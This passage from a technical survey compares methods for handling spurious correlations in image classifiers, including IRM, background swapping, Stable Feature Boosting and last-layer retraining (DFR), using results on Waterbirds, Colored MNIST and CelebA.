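Causation gives a reason to expect such a subset to exist. A causal mechanism is a property of the world, so it should keep working the same way when its inputs change. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues show that if environments differ only through interventions on variables other than $Y$, the direct causes of $Y$ satisfy the first two assumptions.

For images, the strength of this case depends on where the labels come from. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that most image classification is causal, because a person looked at the pixels and wrote down the label. The relation between the whole image and the label is then often stable, and they concede that standard training has a good chance of success. It can still fail if there is too little data or if the new images are unlike any in the training set. When the label comes from elsewhere, such as a biopsy result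 used to label an X-ray, the relation can change between environments, and they expect the search for invariance to help more.

To find an invariant subset, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues fit a regression on each subset of features and discard the subsets whose errors are distributed differently in different environments. They then choose the remaining subset with the lowest validation error. Peters and colleagues, who want to identify causes rather than make predictions, keep only the features that all the remaining subsets share. If the environments are identical, no subset is discarded, so the method of Peters and colleagues keeps no features, while the Rojas-Carulla method keeps them all.

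Neither search works on raw images. There are $2^p$ subsets of $p$ features, far too many to try when the features are the pixels of a photograph. A single pixel is also not a consistent feature, since it may show part of a gull in one picture and part of a lake in the next. The removal methods for images therefore need another way to separate core features from spurious ones.

### Changing the training images

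If someone marks where the object is, a program can make the background useless as a cue. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, make two new images from each training image $x$. The counterfactual image $x_{\text{cf}}$ keeps the background and replaces the object with a filling, for instance one painted by a generative model. Its label is "not $y$". The factual image $x_{\text{f}}$ keeps the object, replaces the background with noise or shuffled pixels, and has the original label. The loss has one term for each image:

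$$L = -\log P(y \mid x) \;-\; \log\big(1 - P(y \mid x_{\text{cf}})\big) \;-\; \log P(y \mid x_{\text{f}}).$$

The second term penalises the network for predicting "waterbird" when only the lake is left, and the third penalises it for no longer predicting "waterbird" when the lake is removed. Chang and colleagues also tried a saliency penalty, which penalises the network when the correct class's score depends on pixels outside the object.

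The Waterbirds test images fall into two groups, birds on their usual backgrounds and birds on the opposite ones. The hardest ImageNet-9 test puts each object on a background from a different category. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the best filling for each dataset.

| Training | Waterbirds, usual background | Waterbirds, opposite background | ImageNet-9, original images | ImageNet-9, wrong background |
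|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.4 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 47.5 |
| With factual images | 98.4 | 80.7 | 83.5 | 53.3 |
| With counterfactual images | 95.2 | 85.6 | 80.5 | 50.0 |
| With both | 94.8 | 89.6 | 81.2 | 54.2 |
| With both and the saliency penalty | 94.8 | 90.6 | 81.9 | 55.5 |

On Waterbirds, the full method gained 14.5 points where the correlation broke and lost 3.6 where it held. The loss came from the counterfactual images. Factual images alone caused no loss on Waterbirds and raised accuracy on the original ImageNet-9 images. Chang and colleagues suggest the increase may come from giving the network more pictures of the objects to learn from.

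The third test used ordinary photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras at 20 locations. The best combination raised the AUC from 0.702 to 0.740 at locations absent from training, and from 0.821 to 0.869 at locations included in it. Removing spurious features therefore does not always reduce accuracy on ordinary data.

On Waterbirds, a strong saliency penalty produced the saliency maps that best matched the birds, but accuracy on opposite backgrounds fell to 72.4%, lower than with standard training. A map centred on the bird is therefore weak evidence that the network will classify birds accurately on a new background.

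The method of Chang and colleagues requires a box or outline around the object in every training image. Roder and Schweighofer (2026) reduce this labelling in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*. Their method, AutoBackSwap, first trains a small detector to mark each patch of an image as object or background. For Waterbirds, they labelled 287 images to train the detector, about 5% of the training data. A generative model then fills the hole that the object leaves in each background. Throughout training, AutoBackSwap pastes objects onto randomly chosen backgrounds, so the background stops predicting the label.

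AutoBackSwap was compared with three other methods on Waterbirds, with and without the 240 training images in which bird and background don't match. Removing those images lowered worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 33.4% for standard training, from 82.2% to 27.6% for group DRO and from 85.7% to 79.1% for Chang and colleagues' method. AutoBackSwap scored above 92% with the images and 92.2% without them. Group DRO needs examples from the rare groups, which are empty once the images are removed, whereas pasting birds onto different backgrounds creates the missing combinations.

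Gains elsewhere were less consistent. On the easiest version of Spawrious, a dataset of generated dog pictures, AutoBackSwap reached 88.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 89.1% for standard training. On the hard version of the many-to-many task, it raised worst-group accuracy from 51.3% to 64.3%, slightly below the 66.7% reached by Chang and colleagues' method.

The experiments do not show how much background swapping reduces accuracy on ordinary data. Roder and Schweighofer report accuracy over all the test images, and in Waterbirds half of those show the bird on the unusual background. The large gain on these images would hide a small loss on images with the usual background. The quality of the masks also matters. Results barely changed when the detector's training labels included some background around the bird, but worsened sharply when the labels left out parts of the bird, presumably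 because those parts then remained in the images used as backgrounds.

Both methods assume the spurious feature lies outside the object. Chang and colleagues say their approach could handle a misleading colour on the object itself, but only if someone knows about the colour and generates suitable images.

### Gradient reversal

A cue that nobody can cut out of the picture may still be removable from the features that the network computes. One such method is gradient reversal, which Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky introduced in 2014. As Roder and Schweighofer describe it, the network has a shared part that extracts features and two heads that read them. One head predicts the label and the other predicts the spurious attribute, such as the background. The second head learns in the usual way, but the training program flips the sign of its gradient before passing it back to the shared part.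 With $\theta$ for the shared part's weights, $\eta$ for the step size and $\lambda$ for the strength of the reversal, each step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{label}}}{\partial \theta} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{spurious}}}{\partial \theta}\right).$$

Training therefore changes the shared features to make the label easier to predict and the background harder to predict. If training succeeds, the second head predicts the background no better than chance, and the label head has no background information to use.

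Roder and Schweighofer tested CORAL, which is related to gradient reversal and makes the variances and covariances of the features match across environments. They did not test gradient reversal itself. On the usual Waterbirds data, CORAL raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 78.4% and left plain accuracy at 93.6%. Without the minority groups, its worst-group accuracy was 22.0%, compared with 33.4% for standard training.

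Arjovsky and colleagues object that methods of this family can enforce the wrong invariance, because they make the features have the same distribution in every environment, while core features may be more common in some environments than in others. In the Waterbirds training set, about 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds, compared with fewer than 2% of those on land. Features that carry no information about the background must therefore also lose some information about the bird, which lowers accuracy. Arjovsky and colleagues instead propose the weaker requirement that the relation between features and label be the same in every environment.

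### Invariant risk minimisation

Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for features $\Phi$ on top of which a single classifier $w$ is the best possible in every training environment. With $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \; \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e.$$

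Colored MNIST, the set of red and green digits, shows why the constraint excludes colour. A classifier that relies on colour with 85% confidence is optimal in neither training environment, because it is too confident in the first, where colour matches the label 80% of the time, and not confident enough in the second, where colour matches 90% of the time. The digit's shape is equally reliable in both environments, so a single classifier that uses shape can be optimal in both.

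The constraint contains a minimisation of its own, which makes the problem very hard to solve. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. They let $\Phi$ produce the final prediction, multiply it by a dummy number $w$ fixed at 1, and measure whether changing that number would lower the loss:

$$\min_{\Phi} \; \sum_{e} \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\|\nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\big\|^2 \Big).$$

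For the classifier that relies on colour, a multiplier below 1 would lower the loss in the first environment, and a multiplier above 1 would lower it in the second, so both gradients are non-zero and the penalty grows. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight given to invariance relative to accuracy.

On Colored MNIST, standard training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments, where colour usually indicates the right label, and 17.1% in the test environment, where it usually indicates the wrong one. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) reached 70.8% and 66.9%, a loss of almost 17 points in the training environments and a gain of about 50 in the test environment. A network trained on greyscale digits scored 73.5% and 73.0%, so most of IRM's loss in the training environments comes from giving up colour, and the rest is a shortcoming of the method.

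Training for the worse of the two environments would not have achieved this. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that such training amounts to minimising some weighted average of the environments' errors, and in any mixture of the two, colour still agrees with the label at least 80% of the time. Group DRO can succeed on Waterbirds because the groups in that dataset include birds on the wrong background.

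The main objection to IRM is that it may fail to find the invariant features. Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee covers only linear models. If there are $d$ inputs and the features have rank $r$ (roughly, the number of independent directions they keep), it requires about

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

sufficiently different environments. With 100 inputs and rank 50, that is 52. They tried to extend the guarantee to nonlinear features and could not.

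Later work found further problems. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) cites a result by Rosenfeld and colleagues that the penalised version is guaranteed to find the invariant classifier only when there are more environments than spurious correlations. Even then, the penalty can be close to zero for a model that still uses spurious features, if each environment supplies too little data. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) constructs a simple setting in which IRM selects an invariant predictor that generalises worse than another invariant predictor. It also notes that a predictor may be invariant over the true distributions but not over a finite sample from them.

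Arjovsky and colleagues reply that the linear theorem is pessimistic and that two environments were often enough in their experiments. They conjecture that in many problems only the causal features can match across even two environments, but their image experiment had a single spurious feature, whose strength they varied on purpose.

Later methods address the shortage of environments. Ye and colleagues describe EIIL, which infers environments when nobody has labelled them. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes ZIN, which learns how much weight to give each of several environments. ZIN assumes that the training environments are mixtures of a fixed number of linearly independent ones. Such methods replace the labels with an assumption about the structure of the data, so they still need the spurious correlation to vary within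 the training set.

### Penalties set by estimated causal effects

The methods so far treat a feature as either spurious or not, so a mistake in sorting the features makes the network ignore something useful. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, avoid the sorting. Their method, AutoACER, first estimates how much each attribute $a_i$ affects the label, written $\text{TE}_i$. It then trains a classifier $f$ whose predictions should change by that amount when the attribute changes:

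$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, \ell(f(x), y) + R \sum_i \big( f(x_{a_i}) - f(x_{a_i'}) - \text{TE}_i \big)^2 \Big].$$

Here $x_{a_i'}$ is the same input with attribute $i$ changed, and $R$ sets the strength of the penalty. If rotating a digit has no effect on the true label, it should not affect the prediction either. The classifier may use colour only as far as colour affects the true label.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on synthetic sentences, tweets and handwritten digits, but not on photographs. In the digit task, the label depends on both the digit (3 or 4) and its colour, and rotation is the spurious attribute. AutoACER's average accuracy was similar to or better than that of standard training on all three datasets, and on most of them its predictions changed the least when the spurious attribute changed. Because the average combines groups where the correlation holds with groups where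 it breaks, it can't be used to determine whether the method loses accuracy on ordinary data.

The estimates are poor when the correlation is strong. When rotation agreed with the other two attributes in 99% of images, the two estimators gave values of 0.27 and 0.31 for its effect on the label, although the true effect is zero. But Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a simplified linear classifier, the exact values do not matter as long as the estimated effects of the core attributes are sufficiently larger than those of the spurious ones. They offer no guarantee for data in which the label causes the features. The method also needs attribute labels on the training data and a way to produce a version of each input with the attribute changed, which is easy for rotation but much harder for habitat.

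### Having to name the spurious feature

Most of these methods require somebody to know what to remove. Gradient reversal needs a label for the spurious attribute, and AutoACER needs a list of candidate attributes. This is a serious objection if nobody suspects the harmful cue, such as the make of a scanner.

An algorithm also cannot assume that the easy features are the spurious ones. Colour is spurious in Colored MNIST but a core feature in Kumar and colleagues' digit task. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that methods that treat simple features as suspect fail when the task is to classify colour.

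One reply from defenders of causal features is to identify the core feature instead of listing the spurious ones. Chang and colleagues ask annotators to mark the animal, which also removes background cues that nobody has thought of. Roder and Schweighofer reduce the number of images that need marking to a few hundred. Marking does not help with cues that lie on the object or cover the whole image, such as traces of the camera.

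The other reply is to detect the spurious feature from its effect on a trained network. Li and colleagues compute the average feature vector, or centroid, of each class. If most circles are red, most stars are purple, and the network relies heavily on colour, a purple circle will be closer to the centroid of the stars than to that of the circles. They treat such images as the minority group of their class and the rest as the majority, then average the two groups with equal weight to estimate where the class's centroid would be without the bias. They then learn a transformation that moves all the images of the class towards that point, and train a new classifier on the result. They report an average gain of 20 points in worst-group accuracy over standard training on four image and text tasks and one medical dataset.

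Their proof needs the spurious feature to be strong. In their model the core feature has strength 1, the spurious feature has strength $B$, and the two agree in a fraction $\rho$ of images. The groups separate when

$$(2\rho - 1)^2 B^4 > 1.$$

At $\rho = 0.95$, as on Waterbirds, $B$ only has to exceed about 1.05. At $\rho = 0.6$ it has to exceed 2.2, so the method could miss a weaker correlation, though a network may also rely on it less. The method also needs some purple circles in the training data. If every circle is red, no image falls near the wrong centroid, and identifying the spurious feature requires outside knowledge, such as a mask around the object.

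## The case for using spurious features while they predict

The second position is that a classifier should use spurious features for as long as they predict the label. Removing the background is easy to defend when the bird fills the picture. It is harder to defend when the bird is a distant grey shape or reeds hide everything but its back, because the lake may then be the best evidence in the image.

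*Should Bias be Eliminated?* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a picture could show either a cow or a camel, people often make an educated guess from the background. Lynch and colleagues, who built the Spawrious benchmark to detect classifiers that rely on backgrounds, also accept that spurious features are not always harmful, because humans use context too.

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, list noisy core features among the known reasons why removal lowers accuracy. If the core features are noisy or not expressive enough, even the best possible model needs the spurious feature to reach the highest accuracy. (Whether removal can cost accuracy when the core features are sufficient is a separate question.)

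Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026), in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, put this as an inequality. Let $X_S$ be the stable features, whose relation to the label $Y$ is the same in every environment, and $X_U$ the unstable ones. Write $H$ for entropy, the uncertainty about the label that remains once the features are known. If the unstable features carry any information about the label that the stable ones lack, then in every environment $e$

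$$H_e(Y \mid X_S, X_U) < H(Y \mid X_S).$$

The performance of a model restricted to stable features is therefore limited. But the left-hand side of the inequality describes the best predictor *for that environment*, which may do very badly in another. Although the inequality shows that the information exists, it doesn't show that a single fixed model can use it everywhere.

### A worked example

Suppose a core feature matches a binary label in 80% of images and a spurious feature matches it in 90%. The two labels are equally common, and the features' errors are independent given the label. In the reversed setting, the spurious feature matches the label in only 10% of images.

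| Core feature | Spurious feature | Share of images, usual setting | Share of images, reversed setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 72% | 8% |
| right | wrong | 8% | 72% |
| wrong | right | 18% | 2% |
| wrong | wrong | 2% | 18% |

When the spurious and core features disagree in the usual setting, the spurious one is right more than twice as often (18% of images against 8%). The best rule is therefore to always follow the spurious feature, which gives 90% accuracy, compared with 80% for a model that uses only the core feature. In the reversed setting, following the spurious feature gives 10% accuracy, while the core model still gets 80%.

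If a share $q$ of the images in use comes from the reversed setting, the spurious feature gives the better result only while

$$0.9(1-q) + 0.1q \;=\; 0.9 - 0.8q \;>\; 0.8,$$

that is, while $q$ is below 12.5%. The threshold is low because following the spurious feature gains 10 points in the usual setting and loses 70 in the reversed one, so seven usual images are needed to pay for each reversed one.

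The break-even share is higher when the correlation changes less. If the correlation disappears, so that the spurious feature matches the label half the time, the share rises to 25%. If the match only weakens from 90% to 85%, following the spurious feature is still more accurate than the core model, even when every image comes from the changed setting. The choice between the two rules therefore depends on how much the correlation is likely to change as well as how often.

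A classifier that could distinguish the two settings could do better than either rule. It would follow the feature where the feature is right 90% of the time and predict the opposite where it is wrong 90% of the time, scoring 90% in both.

### Relearning the correlation without labels

Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, propose a way to come close to that score without labelled images from the new setting. Their method, Stable Feature Boosting (SFB), keeps the spurious features but relearns how they relate to the label, using predictions from the stable features in place of labels.

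During training, the network splits its features into a stable part and an unstable part. All the training environments share one classifier for the stable part, and each has its own classifier for the unstable part. The training objective includes a stability penalty, such as the one from IRM, and a penalty that pushes the two parts towards independence given the label. The researchers then calibrate the stable classifier so that, for example, it is right on about 80% of the images where it gives a probability of 80%.

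In the new environment, the algorithm works on a collection of unlabelled images:

1. The stable classifier gives each image a pseudo-label $\hat Y$, in the form of a probability.
2. The algorithm estimates how accurate the pseudo-labels are on each class, $\epsilon_0 = \Pr[\hat Y=0 \mid Y=0]$ and $\epsilon_1 = \Pr[\hat Y=1 \mid Y=1]$. Calibration makes this possible without true labels.
3. It trains a new classifier to predict the pseudo-labels from the unstable features alone.
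4. It corrects that classifier for the errors in the pseudo-labels:

$$\Pr[Y=1 \mid X_U] = \frac{\Pr[\hat Y=1 \mid X_U] + \epsilon_0 - 1}{\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 - 1}.$$

5. It combines the two predictions, using $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$:

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr[Y=1 \mid X_S, X_U] = \operatorname{logit}\Pr[Y=1 \mid X_S] + \operatorname{logit}\Pr[Y=1 \mid X_U] - \operatorname{logit}\Pr[Y=1].$$

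The worked example illustrates the correction. The core feature is the bird, the spurious feature is the background, and in the reversed setting only 10% of the birds on water are waterbirds. Suppose, for simplicity, that the pseudo-label is whatever the core feature indicates, so it is right 80% of the time. Among birds on water, the pseudo-label is then "waterbird" in $0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 26\%$ of cases. The correction recovers the true figure, $(0.26 + 0.8 - 1)/0.6 = 0.1$. The algorithm has learned that water now indicates a landbird, and its accuracy rises to 90%, above the 80% accuracy of the pseudo-labels it learned from.

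The background has more influence on the combined odds when the bird is unclear. Suppose the classes are equally common and the background favours "landbird" by 9 to 1. If the bird is clear and favours "waterbird" by 99 to 1, the combined odds are 11 to 1 for "waterbird". If the bird is blurred and favours "waterbird" by only 3 to 2, the combined odds are 6 to 1 for "landbird".

All this assumes that the stable and unstable features are conditionally independent given the label. The stable classifier must then be wrong equally often on waterbirds over water and over land. If glare from the water makes birds harder to recognise, the pseudo-labels are less accurate for birds over water, and the correction uses the wrong error rates.

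Eastwood and colleagues show that the condition can't simply be dropped. Suppose two features are each on or off at random. In one case, the label is positive when both are on. In the other, it is positive when the first is on and the second is off. The unlabelled images and the label's relation to the first feature are the same in both cases, so the available data can't distinguish them, even though the second feature has the opposite relation to the label.

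The stable classifier must also beat chance, that is, $\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 > 1$. With unlimited unlabelled images, any margin above chance is enough. In practice, a small margin is a problem because the correction divides by $\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 - 1$. If the classifier is right 51% of the time on each class, the divisor is 0.02, which multiplies errors in the fitted probabilities by 50.

### Results of adaptation

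On the usual Colored MNIST test, where colour matches the label in 10% of images, SFB scored 70.6% before adaptation and 88.1% after. A network trained on labelled images from the test environment scored 89.9%. Treating the pseudo-labels as true labels raised SFB's accuracy only to 78.0%. The correction in step 4 raised it to 83.4%, and calibration and repeated rounds of pseudo-labelling accounted for most of the remaining gain.

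Eastwood and colleagues also varied how often colour matches the label in the test images. The table gives accuracy in percent. "IRM with pseudo-labels" retrains the whole IRM network on its own predictions, without the correction.

| Colour matches label | Standard training | IRM | IRM with pseudo-labels | SFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.5 | 70.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| 90% | 88.5 | 70.3 | 89.4 | 90.5 |
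| 70% | 70.6 | 70.2 | 68.7 | 71.0 |
| 50% | 52.5 | 69.9 | 63.5 | 69.2 |
| 30% | 34.7 | 69.7 | 67.5 | 71.2 |
| 10% | 16.4 | 69.6 | 87.2 | 88.7 |
| 0% | 7.6 | 69.4 | 98.2 | 98.9 |

Simple pseudo-labelling on top of IRM does almost as well as SFB when colour is very informative in either direction. SFB does better in the middle rows, where colour carries little information and uncorrected pseudo-labelling loses several points. The test is favourable to SFB because the designers of Colored MNIST made colour and shape independent given the label. Eastwood and colleagues also chose training settings using a validation set from the test environment, which they describe as far from ideal but hard to avoid on this dataset.

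The gains on more realistic images are smaller. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, and each style serves in turn as the unseen environment. Adaptation raised SFB's accuracy by 2.1 to 2.9 points on all four styles. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals, adaptation raised accuracy from 89.8% to 90.3%, while standard training and IRM both reached 90.2%. Better tuning had already raised those two methods from about 70%, a far larger gain than adaptation added. Eastwood and colleagues note that SFB can be expected to help only where enforcing stability helps. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) describes the practical benefits of unlabelled test data in general as mixed.

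SFB still improved from 74.9% to 88.6% on synthetic data that violates conditional independence. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the violation may have been weak in the test environment, or that a weaker condition, not yet identified, is enough.

### Other ways to use both kinds of feature

Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) assume in *Beyond Invariance* that only the joint distribution of the label and the spurious attribute changes, so a waterbird on land looks the same everywhere but may be more or less common. Their algorithm estimates the new proportions of these groups from unlabelled test images and adjusts the predictions to match. They report better results than invariance methods and standard training on several image and text datasets and on chest X-rays. Eastwood and colleagues object that the method needs labels for the spurious attribute, which are rarely available. In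 *Adapting to Shifting Correlations with Unlabeled Data Calibration*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues argue more broadly that earlier adaptation methods rely on unrealistic assumptions or cannot handle several confounding features at once.

Li, Deng and colleagues developed the most direct successor to SFB, Bias-Aware Generalization (BAG). They object that SFB relies too heavily on the stable features, which may carry little information or be poorly learned. SFB also assumes that these features support the same prediction everywhere. If cows are much more common at a new site, an ambiguous shape is more likely to be a cow than it was in training, so the stable classifier's probabilities are wrong.

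BAG deals with the first problem by using the background $b$ to infer which environment $e$ an image probably comes from, and then weighting a set of classifiers, one per environment:

$$q(y \mid b) = \sum_e p(e \mid b)\, p(y \mid b, e).$$

To address the second problem, the method keeps SFB's correction but learns how common each class is instead of treating that as fixed. Li, Deng and colleagues report consistent improvements over both invariance methods and earlier methods that use spurious features. Their guarantee that the network can separate object from background holds only if there is at least one more environment than the background has dimensions and the environments differ sufficiently. The weighted sum can reuse only relations that held in some training environment, so the correction has to handle a complete reversal.

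Other recent work still adapts the whole model at test time. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports average accuracy 4.54% higher than the next-best method on Colored MNIST and 1.37% higher on Waterbirds.

Diaz and colleagues avoid adaptation in MaskGen, their method for outlining structures in three-dimensional medical scans. The model receives both the raw scan and a set of stable features from a separate, frozen network, and training randomly hides some of these inputs so that the model can't rely on the raw scan alone. They report strong gains across changes of scanner, hospital and disease. They also found that stable features alone did no better than raw scans with extensive data augmentation, which supports the case against discarding the rest. However, their proof shows only that the model will make some use of the stable features, and it puts no limit on how heavily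 the model relies on the raw scan when the relation between scan and label changes.

### Unknown shifts and unequal harm

The break-even point is little help without an estimate of $q$, which developers rarely have. Lynch and colleagues describe a case where $q$ would change within months. Summer photographs show one group of animals in the east of Russia and another in the west. In winter, each group migrates to the other's territory in search of food. The correlation between animal and background reverses completely, and a developer could not predict this from the summer photographs. Developers could estimate the current $q$ by labelling a sample of images from the place of use, but the estimate would hold only until conditions changed again.

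Average accuracy also doesn't show which groups the errors fall on. In the usual setting of the worked example, the spurious feature is wrong in 10% of images. A classifier that follows it gets all of those images wrong and the other 90% right, whereas the core model gets 80% right in both groups. Worst-group accuracy is therefore 0% for the first classifier and 80% for the core model, even if the correlation never changes. If the images are medical scans, the classifier with the higher average accuracy misclassifies the scans of every patient in the smaller group. In experiments by Khani and Liang, removing a spurious feature likewise lowered average accuracy but considerably improved results for some groups.

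Adaptation could reduce both problems, but it needs a collection of images from the new setting rather than a single photograph. The images must also come from one setting at a time. If half are from the usual setting of the worked example and half from the reversed one, the background matches the label 50% of the time overall. The algorithm will then correctly learn that the background is uninformative, and accuracy will be 80%, the same as for the core model. Diaz and colleagues add that repeating the procedure for every new site takes expertise and infrastructure that biomedical users often lack.

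The need for a stable classifier is harder to avoid, and Eastwood and colleagues call a stable and calibrated predictor perhaps the greatest challenge in applying SFB. With a different stability penalty, accuracy was 67.0% before adaptation and SFB raised it to only 77.0%, with large differences between runs. Pseudo-labels from a network that relies on colour reduce accuracy once the link between colour and label reverses. When colour matched the label in only 10% of images, retraining the standard network on its own predictions lowered its accuracy from 16.4% to 9.9%. To use spurious features safely, a developer must therefore first solve much of the problem that defenders of causal features have been working on.

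Errors can also build up when adaptation runs continuously. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tracks a network that uses pseudo-labels to adapt to a stream of corrupted ImageNet pictures. Even when the classes were balanced, the pseudo-labels gradually covered fewer of them and errors grew late in the run. When the mix of classes kept changing and adaptation was fast, the range of predicted classes shrank quickly until the model collapsed. Stabilising how often the model assigns each class reduced these failures. But this remedy needs a target frequency for each class, and a uniform target can be wrong at a site where one class is more common than the others.

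## The case for keeping the learned features and changing their weights

The third position is that standard training already teaches a network to recognise the bird. On this view, the network misclassifies waterbirds on land because its last layer gives the background too much weight. A developer can correct that by changing the last layer and leaving the learned features alone.

Most image classifiers have two parts. A long stack of layers turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, its features. (A ResNet50 produces 2,048 of them.) The last layer then multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

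$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x) + b = \sum_j w_j\,\phi_j(x) + b.$$

With two classes, the sign of $f(x)$ gives the label. On Waterbirds, this score is roughly the sum of a contribution from the bird and one from the background. If a gull contributes +2 towards "waterbird" and the forest behind it contributes −3, the total is −1 and the network predicts "landbird", even though its features detect the gull. Halving the weights on the background features would raise the total to +0.5 and correct the prediction.

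### What standard training has already learned

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) removed the background from images to test whether networks had learned the bird features. They trained ResNet50 networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the images, and another network on birds against plain grey. The table shows each network's worst-group accuracy in percent.

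| Training images | Tested with real backgrounds | Tested on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Plain grey background | 75.2 | 95.5 |

On grey test images, all four networks score within two points of each other. Even the network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background could tell the birds apart once the background was gone. The network trained without backgrounds (bottom row) does poorly when they return, presumably because it never had to learn to ignore them. Removal methods could cause the same problem.

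### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues call their correction deep feature reweighting (DFR). It has four steps:

1. Train the whole network on all the training images in the standard way.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Collect a small set $\hat D$ of images in which every group is equally common, preferably held-out images that the network has not trained on.
4. Fit a new last layer to $\hat D$ by logistic regression.

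With labels $y = \pm 1$, the fourth step solves

$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \frac{1}{|\hat D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in \hat D} \log\!\big(1+e^{-y\,(w\cdot\phi(x)+b)}\big) + \lambda\,\|w\|_1.$$

In $\hat D$ the background matches the label only half the time, so putting weight on it no longer lowers the loss. The penalty $\lambda\|w\|_1$ pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero, which matters when there are 2,048 weights and few images. Kirichenko and colleagues fit the layer ten times on different balanced subsets and average the weights.

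On Waterbirds, reweighting the learned features raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% and lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is gender. Only 1% of the training images show blond men. Worst-group accuracy there rose from 46.9% to 88.3%, and average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%.

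Even with the learned features kept, the new last layer makes about four more errors than the original per hundred images like the training images, on both datasets. But because the two layers share features, a developer can keep both and use the original wherever the old correlation still holds.

The loss can also be smaller. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet-trained network on ImageNet-9 pictures with randomly swapped backgrounds. Accuracy improved on unfamiliar backgrounds, including paintings. When they added the original pictures to the retraining set, accuracy on original test pictures fell only slightly.

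Changing the weights has a limited effect, however. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on Stylized ImageNet, in which a style-transfer program has replaced the texture of every picture. On test images whose shape and texture conflict, the network's tendency to classify by shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training a whole network on the stylised pictures raised it to 81.4%.

### Group DRO and group balancing

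The main alternatives train the whole network with more emphasis on the rare groups. One is group DRO. With $n_g$ training images in group $g$, its full objective adds a term for group size to the worst-group loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \left( \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) \;+\; \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right).$$

The term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ gives small groups extra priority, because a network's loss on new images from a small group is usually higher than its training loss. On Waterbirds the term is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land. In practice the algorithm trains on all groups at once and gives more weight to those whose loss has been high, which is more stable than training only on the current worst group.

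A large network can memorise 56 images. The loss of every group then approaches zero, and taking the maximum over groups no longer makes much difference. Group DRO therefore needs strong regularisation, such as a heavy penalty on large weights, or early stopping.

Group balancing is simpler. A developer discards images at random until every group is the size of the smallest, then trains in the standard way. On Waterbirds this leaves 224 of the 4,795 images. The developer can instead keep all the images and draw the rare groups more often, or give their loss more weight.

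Group DRO and group balancing require a group label for every training image, while DFR requires group labels only for the held-out images. Just Train Twice treats the images that a first network misclassifies as likely members of rare groups and gives them more weight when training a second network. It uses group labels only to choose its settings. The table gives the worst-group accuracy followed by the average accuracy, in percent, as reported by Kirichenko and colleagues.

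| Method | Group labels on training images | Group labels on held-out images | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | no | no | 74.9 / 98.1 | 46.9 / 95.3 |
| Just Train Twice | no | for settings | 86.7 / 93.3 | 81.1 / 88.0 |
| Group-balanced subset | yes | for settings | 89.1 / not given | 85.6 / not given |
| Group DRO | yes | for settings | 91.4 / 93.5 | 88.9 / 92.9 |
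| DFR | no | for settings and last layer | 92.9 / 94.2 | 88.3 / 91.3 |

DFR performs about as well as group DRO while using far fewer group labels. It has a slight advantage in this comparison because it trains on held-out images that group DRO uses only to choose settings.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, then investigated whether group DRO learns better features or only better weights. They trained networks with standard training and with group DRO, then applied DFR to each. On Waterbirds, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1% for standard training, while group DRO went from 90.6% to 90.0%. (Papers report different pre-DFR figures for standard training because their training settings differ.) After DFR, no robust training method beat standard training by more than one or two points on any of the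 image and text datasets they tried.

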